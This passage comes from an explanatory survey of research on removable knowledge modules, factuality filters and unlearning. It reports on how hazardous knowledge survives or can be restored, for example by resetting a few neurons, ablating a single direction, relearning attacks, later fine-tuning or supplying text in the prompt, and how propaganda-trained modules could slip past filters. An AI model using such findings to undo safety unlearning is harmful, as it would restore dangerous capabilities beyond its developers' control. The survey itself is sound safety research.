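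In one version, all 25 cards write three passages each, and three filters reduce the 75 passages to three:

1. The relevance filter turns the question and each passage into vectors and keeps the five passages closest to the question.
2. The pruning filter summarises each of these so that several fit in the prompt.
3. The factuality filter scores each passage and selects three.

The factuality score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures whether the summary is faithful to the original passage, and the other how well the passage agrees with the most supportive text that a Wikipedia search finds. In another version, the main model's output indicates whether more information is needed and, if so, which card to use.

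The main model was OpenAI's Codex, whose knowledge ended before the 2022 US midterm elections. Feng and colleagues trained one card on news about the elections and asked Codex who had won each of 510 races. Codex alone named 55.1% of the winners correctly, and with the cards it named up to 87.5%. In the 88 races that the incumbent didn't win, the cards raised the number of correct answers from one to as many as 77. A retrieval system with the same news articles scored 52.1%, though a better search would probably have found more of the winners.

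Each filter can let errors through. The relevance filter always keeps five passages, even if none is useful, and a passage can be close to the question without answering it. When the test offered only two candidates per race, Codex scored 90.9% alone but 81.6% with the version that always adds text. The filter can also miss the second fact that a two-hop question needs, as in the earlier example of Zint's spouse.

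The pruning filter can drop a qualification when it summarises a passage. One of Feng and colleagues' sample passages reports a rumour that a senator will retire, and a summary could present this as fact. The faithfulness score is meant to catch such changes, but a perfect summary of a false passage also receives the maximum score.

In a test on detecting misinformation, removing the factuality filter hurt performance more than removing either of the other filters. Its main weakness is new information, which Wikipedia may not yet contain. Suppose two passages have perfect summaries, and the search gives 0.3 to a false claim about a well-covered subject and 0.1 to a true report from yesterday. The false passage would rank higher, with a score of 0.65 against 0.55.

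The filter picks at random among the highest-scoring passages, with probabilities proportional to exp(score), so that new information has a chance of being selected. This also gives false passages a better chance. A passage with a score of 0.9 is only about twice as likely (exp(0.7)) to be chosen as one with a score of 0.2, provided both are among the top scorers. Feng and colleagues warn that someone could train a card on propaganda and label it as an ordinary subject. The factuality filter would be the main defence, and it is weakest on recent events, where propaganda is hardest to check.

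None of the filters checks the final answer. For one Indiana race, Codex named the wrong winner without the cards and a different wrong winner with them.

### Asking for a level of accuracy

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, apply the control to the answer itself. In what they call factuality-controlled generation, the user supplies a question x and a level c between 0 and 1. The model should produce an output o such that

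f(o) ≥ c

while including as many facts as it can. Here f is factual precision, measured against Wikipedia. A level of 0.8 therefore allows one unsupported claim in five. It doesn't mean that the model is at least 80% sure of every claim.

No training data for this task existed, so the researchers made their own from a model's biographies. GPT-4 splits each biography into claims. The model then judges each claim true or false, and its confidence is

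h = p("True") / ( p("True") + p("False") )

A program removes claims one by one, starting with the lowest confidence, until the rest reach level c. GPT-4 joins the remaining claims into a paragraph, which becomes the training answer for that question and level.

The invented biography of Ada Renwick from the first section shows how this works. Its precision starts at 4/7, or 0.57. The confidence values here are also invented.

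| Claim, in order of removal | Confidence | Supported? | Precision of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won the medal in 1951 | 0.20 | No | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| She won a national science medal | 0.40 | No | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| She catalogued the mosses of Skye | 0.60 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| She was born in Perth | 0.65 | No | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| She was born in 1902 | 0.70 | Yes | |
| Renwick was Scottish | 0.95 | Yes | |
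| Renwick was a botanist | 0.97 | Yes | |

For c = 0.8, the program stops after removing both claims about the medal, so the wrong birthplace remains. For c = 1, it must remove the birthplace too. The model assigned lower confidence to the claim about mosses than to the birthplace, so the program removes that true claim first, and the answer becomes "Renwick was a Scottish botanist, born in 1902."

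Gong and colleagues made 3,302 training examples from biographies of 450 people, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on them and tested it on 183 other people. These are the percentages of outputs that reached the requested level:

| | c = 0.8 | c = 0.9 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No level requested | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| Level requested in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Level requested, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

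The trained model's average precision rose with the requested level, while the untrained model didn't respond usefully to the request. But the trained model still missed the target in more than three-quarters of cases at every level shown, so the setting tends to raise accuracy but doesn't guarantee a minimum. The trained model met the strictest level most often, probably because it wrote fewer claims at that level. At the same precision, it gave slightly more facts than the untrained model.

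The main difficulty is that the program checks claims against Wikipedia when it builds the training data, but the trained model can rely only on its own confidence. Mistral-7B is a small model from 2023, and a model with more reliable confidence should do better. A module containing false claims could still make the method fail. The classifiers in Slocum and colleagues' tests labelled most implanted claims as true, so the model's confidence in such claims may also be high. If so, the model would keep the module's errors and drop true claims in which it had less confidence. Gong and colleagues didn't test the method with modules.

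### Refusals and statistical guarantees

A developer can also train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. In the usual form of this abstention training, the developer asks the model many questions, finds the ones it can't answer reliably, and trains it to respond to those with "I don't know". This suits short questions with one answer. When a model writes a biography, however, it usually gets some claims right and others wrong, so refusing the whole request also leaves out the correct ones.

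Abstention training does not guarantee any particular error rate. It relies on new questions resembling the training questions and on the model's knowledge staying the same. Adding a module can change that knowledge. The model may then keep refusing questions it could now answer with the module, or it may stop refusing altogether, as it did with Pletenev and colleagues' adapters. The developer may therefore need to repeat the training with the module attached.

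Conformal methods do give a guarantee. Gong and colleagues describe a 2024 version by Mohri and Hashimoto, which filters claims after the model has written its answer. The filter's confidence threshold is set from a calibration set, meaning questions whose answers someone has already checked claim by claim. For each answer, a program records the highest confidence the model gave to any false claim. In the Renwick biography this is 0.65, for the birthplace, so removing every claim at or below 0.65 leaves only true ones.

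Suppose the calibration set has 99 biographies and the operator wants at least 90% of filtered answers to contain no false claims. The program sorts the 99 noted values and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. In general, with n answers and a permitted failure rate α, it takes the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. It then removes from each new answer every claim with confidence at or below the threshold.

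If the new question is drawn at random from the same source as the calibration questions, its value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The value is therefore at or below the threshold at least 90% of the time, and in those cases every false claim is deleted. The proof assumes nothing about how good the model is, so the guarantee also holds for a poor model, although meeting it may require deleting almost all of the output.

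The assumption about the source of the questions is strict, so a threshold calibrated on biographies of famous people guarantees nothing about those of obscure people. Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all questions, so the method could fail much more often on a particular subject if it fails less often elsewhere. A claim counts as false if the checkers marked it false, so if they checked against the module's own documents, the guarantee covers only agreement with those documents. Gong and colleagues add that filtering the text afterwards takes extra computation and can make it less fluent.

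The threshold is also valid only for the system that produced the calibration answers. Attaching or removing a module changes both the model's claims and its confidence in them, so the operator would have to recalibrate for every combination of modules in use.

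## Does removing a module remove the knowledge?

An operator who deletes a virology module and says the virology knowledge is gone could mean any of four things. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a model even if the others are false.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer states the knowledge | Wrong answers or refusals across many kinds of question | Whether the weights still hold it |
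| The remaining weights don't hold it | A training record showing that no document with the knowledge changed them | Copies in documents nobody labelled |
| Nobody can restore it cheaply | Slow relearning in an elicitation test | Attackers with more text or computation than the testers |
| The model can't work it out from what remains | Failure on questions whose answers follow from facts it kept | More capable models, and hints in the prompt |

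How much the operator has to show about removal depends on who can access the weights. In a hosted service, the model stays on the operator's servers. The operator chooses which modules are on for each customer and can monitor the conversations, so it mainly needs to show that the model doesn't state the removed knowledge or infer it. If customers can fine-tune the model, it also matters whether fine-tuning can restore that knowledge.

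When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can inspect and retrain them without oversight, and the company can't recall the copies. It therefore needs all four claims to hold. It also has to delete the module before release, because a downloader could turn a switched-off module back on. Roland and colleagues suggest using GRAM this way.

Theft of a model can be worse than its publication, because a company that offers GRAM's virology module to vetted researchers has to keep the module on its servers. A thief who copies everything there gets the module too, even if the company switches it off for ordinary customers.

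### When a different question gets the answer

A low score on one set of questions is the weakest evidence that knowledge has been removed. For example, when Pouransari and colleagues blocked part of their memory bank, they showed only that the model stopped giving certain atomic numbers.

Research on unlearning shows that whether a model seems to have forgotten something depends on how it is questioned. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a Microsoft Research study of models that seemed, on standard tests, to have forgotten information. The models could still recall it when the researchers varied the questions and used prompts meant to draw it out. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) tests four unlearning methods with hostile prompts and with questions in other languages. It concludes that doing well on ordinary questions isn't enough to show that a model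 will resist deliberate attempts to recover the information.

Unlearning usually trains on a fact in a single form, and *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that the same fact often survives largely intact in other forms. A model that has learned not to answer "Where was Ada Renwick born?" might still fill in the blank in "Renwick grew up in her native ____". Deleting a module is a different operation, but someone who tests the result with only one kind of question could also miss knowledge that remains in the model.

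### Hidden or gone?

A model can also give wrong answers while its weights still hold the right ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had been trained with various methods to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Their questions came from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. When asked to pick a letter from A to D, as is normal for this test, some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct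 answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

The mechanism that hid the answers differed between models. In the models that looked most successful on the letter test, any text about cybersecurity set off activity that disrupted the rest of the computation. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an informal research note from 2024, had already found something similar in RMU, the method that took only 50 steps to undo in Shilov and colleagues' test. In other models, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers, and later layers suppressed it just before the output.

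In several models, the researchers reset only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers returned to first place. For two other methods, they removed a single shared direction from the model's internal vectors, and the share of correct answers in first place rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. Palit and colleagues reversed spurious forgetting in much the same way.

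NPO, one of the methods that suppressed answers near the output, had passed TOFU's statistical test for forgetting in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Passing that test may therefore not mean that the knowledge has been removed from the weights.

Ranking the right answer first out of four is a modest ability and doesn't show that a model could help with a real attack. The other nine models may have lost the knowledge, or they may still contain it somewhere these tests didn't reach.

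A 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger gives clearer evidence that knowledge had stayed in the weights. They retrained unlearned models on some of the supposedly deleted facts, then asked about other deleted facts that nobody could deduce from the first ones. Accuracy on these returned to 88% of its original level, even though the retraining text didn't contain the answers.

GRAM's elicitation test can't show whether retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches new knowledge, because either could improve the model's predictions of virology papers. Roland and colleagues could find out by putting unrelated facts in a module, retraining the model on only some of them, and testing it on the rest.

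### Planting facts in known weights

Researchers normally can't check whether an unlearning method changed the right weights, because they don't know which weights hold a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing in advance which weights would hold the facts.

The researchers continued training two open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and randomly chose 5% of the eligible weights for each group. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change any weight. This is gradient routing applied to individual weights. The researchers then tried to make the models forget the people in three groups and remember those in the other three.

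A method's localization score is the probability that it changes a random weight from the set that holds the unwanted facts more than a random weight from outside that set. A perfect method scores 1, and a method that changes weights indiscriminately scores 0.5.

The researchers tested three existing methods on email addresses in the smaller model. SimNPO, a relative of NPO, was the best at stopping the model from giving the addresses, but scored only 0.515 for localization, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex did no better. For comparison, the researchers also tested a simple method that was given the exact location of the weights holding the facts. It scored 0.915 for localization, was slightly better than SimNPO at stopping the answers, and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

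They then trained the unlearned models to answer questions about a separate set of invented people and tried 200 times to extract details about the 100 forgotten people. Large portions of the forgotten addresses came back after unlearning with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, and some came back after SimNPO. The fewest came back with the method that was given the right weights to target. Since the extra training was about other people, the recovered addresses must have survived the unlearning.

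SimNPO resisted this test as well as the informed method did on phone numbers and driver's licences, so precision isn't the whole explanation. Some addresses leaked after both methods, perhaps because certain facts are harder to remove.

Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers with sensitive data might do better to confine it to particular weights or modules from the start. They would then know what to delete. But in the experiment, the invented people appeared only in labelled text, and developers can't be sure that the same is true of sensitive information in real training data.

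### How long does ignorance last?

Filtering the training data avoids having to find the right weights, because the model never learns the material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well the effect lasts in models with 6.9 billion weights. A program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strict filter removed all the flagged documents, which were 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a classifier in the last stage of training to let harmless documents back in. The screening took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

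Measuring what the models still knew was difficult because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. The researchers therefore discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare it with the alternatives. Filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

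O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on biological-threat text for 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But the researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large amount, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect obtaining good training text to be harder than running more steps. WMDP's questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material.

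GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the attack was far smaller than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Because GRAM's core learns from some of the sensitive text, an attack of that size might reveal a difference between GRAM and filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the protection by mixing false versions of the biology documents into the training text, expecting the errors to displace the correct facts. The false documents often raised the models' scores instead. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models guess, and that separately written falsehoods didn't form a coherent wrong belief.

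Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models sometimes resisted hostile prompts less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues explain the difference by saying that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be rude or to go along with a harmful request. If they are right, removable modules are better suited to isolating knowledge, such as virology, than unwanted behaviour.

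### What later training does

Developers usually train a model further to follow instructions, often adding reinforcement learning, and customers may then train it on their own documents. Even harmless training can uncover hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal vectors. When they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, this safeguard quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on biological threats didn't change. In *LACUNA*, the training that brought back the email addresses was a form of instruction tuning.

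These results suggest that later training won't restore knowledge that the weights never held. They don't show how later training would affect GRAM, whose core still holds some of the knowledge after a module is removed. Roland and colleagues think later training could either strengthen or weaken the separation. O'Brien and colleagues didn't instruction-tune their filtered models either.

There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. A reward can't supply a fact that is missing from the weights, the prompt and every tool the model can use. It could, however, favour answers that draw on knowledge the model has but doesn't normally state. A developer who ablates a module after reinforcement learning should repeat the removal tests on the final model, because a model that passed before reinforcement learning may not pass afterwards.

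### Copies and shared parts

Knowledge can remain after its module is removed if the base model also learned it from other text, such as unlabelled virology papers in GRAM's training data or forum posts that quote a withdrawn newspaper. Memorization Sinks had labels for every repeated story but still left some of the stories' text in the model.

More precise filtering can catch some of these copies. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, and reports that this works even with imperfect labels. If a farming manual had one paragraph on engineering a virus, for example, token-level filtering should let a developer remove that paragraph and keep the rest.

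Wanted and unwanted knowledge can also share parts of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that helps produce the name "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to remove the hacking fact could damage the biblical one. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

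A module reduces this problem by giving the sensitive subject its own weights. Roland and colleagues looked at individual tokens and found that ablating a GRAM module mostly affected a small set of words specific to the subject. Some overlap can remain, though. If the core needs knowledge of how viruses enter cells to explain vaccines, someone seeking to misuse virology can use that knowledge too.

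Tests of removal can hide the damage this overlap causes. In *LACUNA*, stronger settings for AlphaEdit made the model forget the people it was supposed to remember almost as fast as the people it was supposed to forget. Some methods did so poorly when both groups had the same kind of detail that the researchers always used different kinds, such as email addresses to forget and birth cities to keep. Deleting one patient's diagnosis while keeping another's is a harder task than the one they tested.

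*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) extends WMDP to test whether unlearned information can still be extracted from the model, and whether the model can still answer harmless questions close in meaning to the removed material. For a virology module, the harmless questions might include how a vaccine works or why flu spreads in winter. A model that fails them has lost more knowledge than the operator wanted to remove.

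### Working out what was withheld

A model can sometimes reconstruct a fact that does not appear in any of its remaining text. For example, if a hospital deletes a patient's diagnosis but leaves the list of medicines, the model may be able to infer the illness.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned a language model on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then identify the unnamed city as Paris and use this to answer other questions about it, without having the documents in its prompt or writing out its reasoning. In other experiments, models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased. The ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex patterns.

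A filter that looks for explicit statements would pass every one of those distance documents. But the experiment is a favourable case for inference, because many measurements pointed to one famous city. A long laboratory procedure has many details that other text may not reflect, so a model would have to infer more from less evidence.

None of the module experiments described here tests for this directly. A direct test would delete a module and ask questions whose answers follow from facts in the core. It should let the model reason at length, because a model that fails when it has to answer at once might succeed if it can work through the steps. Chen and colleagues' adapters combined facts far better when the model had learned to write out the intermediate step.

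### Knowledge that arrives in the prompt

The easiest way around a missing module is to give the model the information again. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They wanted questions that experts could answer from memory but other people could answer only with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, even though filtering had kept the facts out of their weights.

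Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using such passages. None of the combinations of safeguards withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt.

This matters less when the information is easy to find because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can search for the passage could read it without the model. The ability is even useful in a hosted service, where the company could keep dual-use knowledge in a database and let the model retrieve from it only for trusted users. The database would be a knowledge module made of text, attached to a base model that never learned its contents. It could also be stored on a different server from the weights, so stealing one wouldn't automatically expose the other.

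The same ability underlies an objection to GRAM: removing a module may achieve little once models can keep learning and re-derive whatever they lack. In an online discussion of the method, Roland and colleagues reply that the objection applies just as much to data filtering, and that both methods would still be worth using. They consider a user who feeds an advanced model huge amounts of virology text, from which it derives instructions for a weapon. The developer of a closed model could monitor that text and intervene before the model gives the instructions. They add that forcing a model to derive the knowledge is no worse than letting it learn virology in training, and that it requires more computation from the user, since the model may have to process millions of tokens first.

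Monitoring doesn't help with published or stolen weights, because no one is watching how they are used. Supplying the virology text takes effort in every setting, but that effort may shrink. A user with the weights could turn the text into a cartridge or an adapter once and then ask any number of questions. A model that searches the web could also find the text without the user's help.

How long removal lasts depends partly on where else the information exists. Textbook virology is in any university library, and a capable model could relearn it fairly quickly. A hospital's patient records may exist nowhere outside the hospital, and if the base model retains no copy of them or information that would reveal them, an outsider would have nothing to restore them from.
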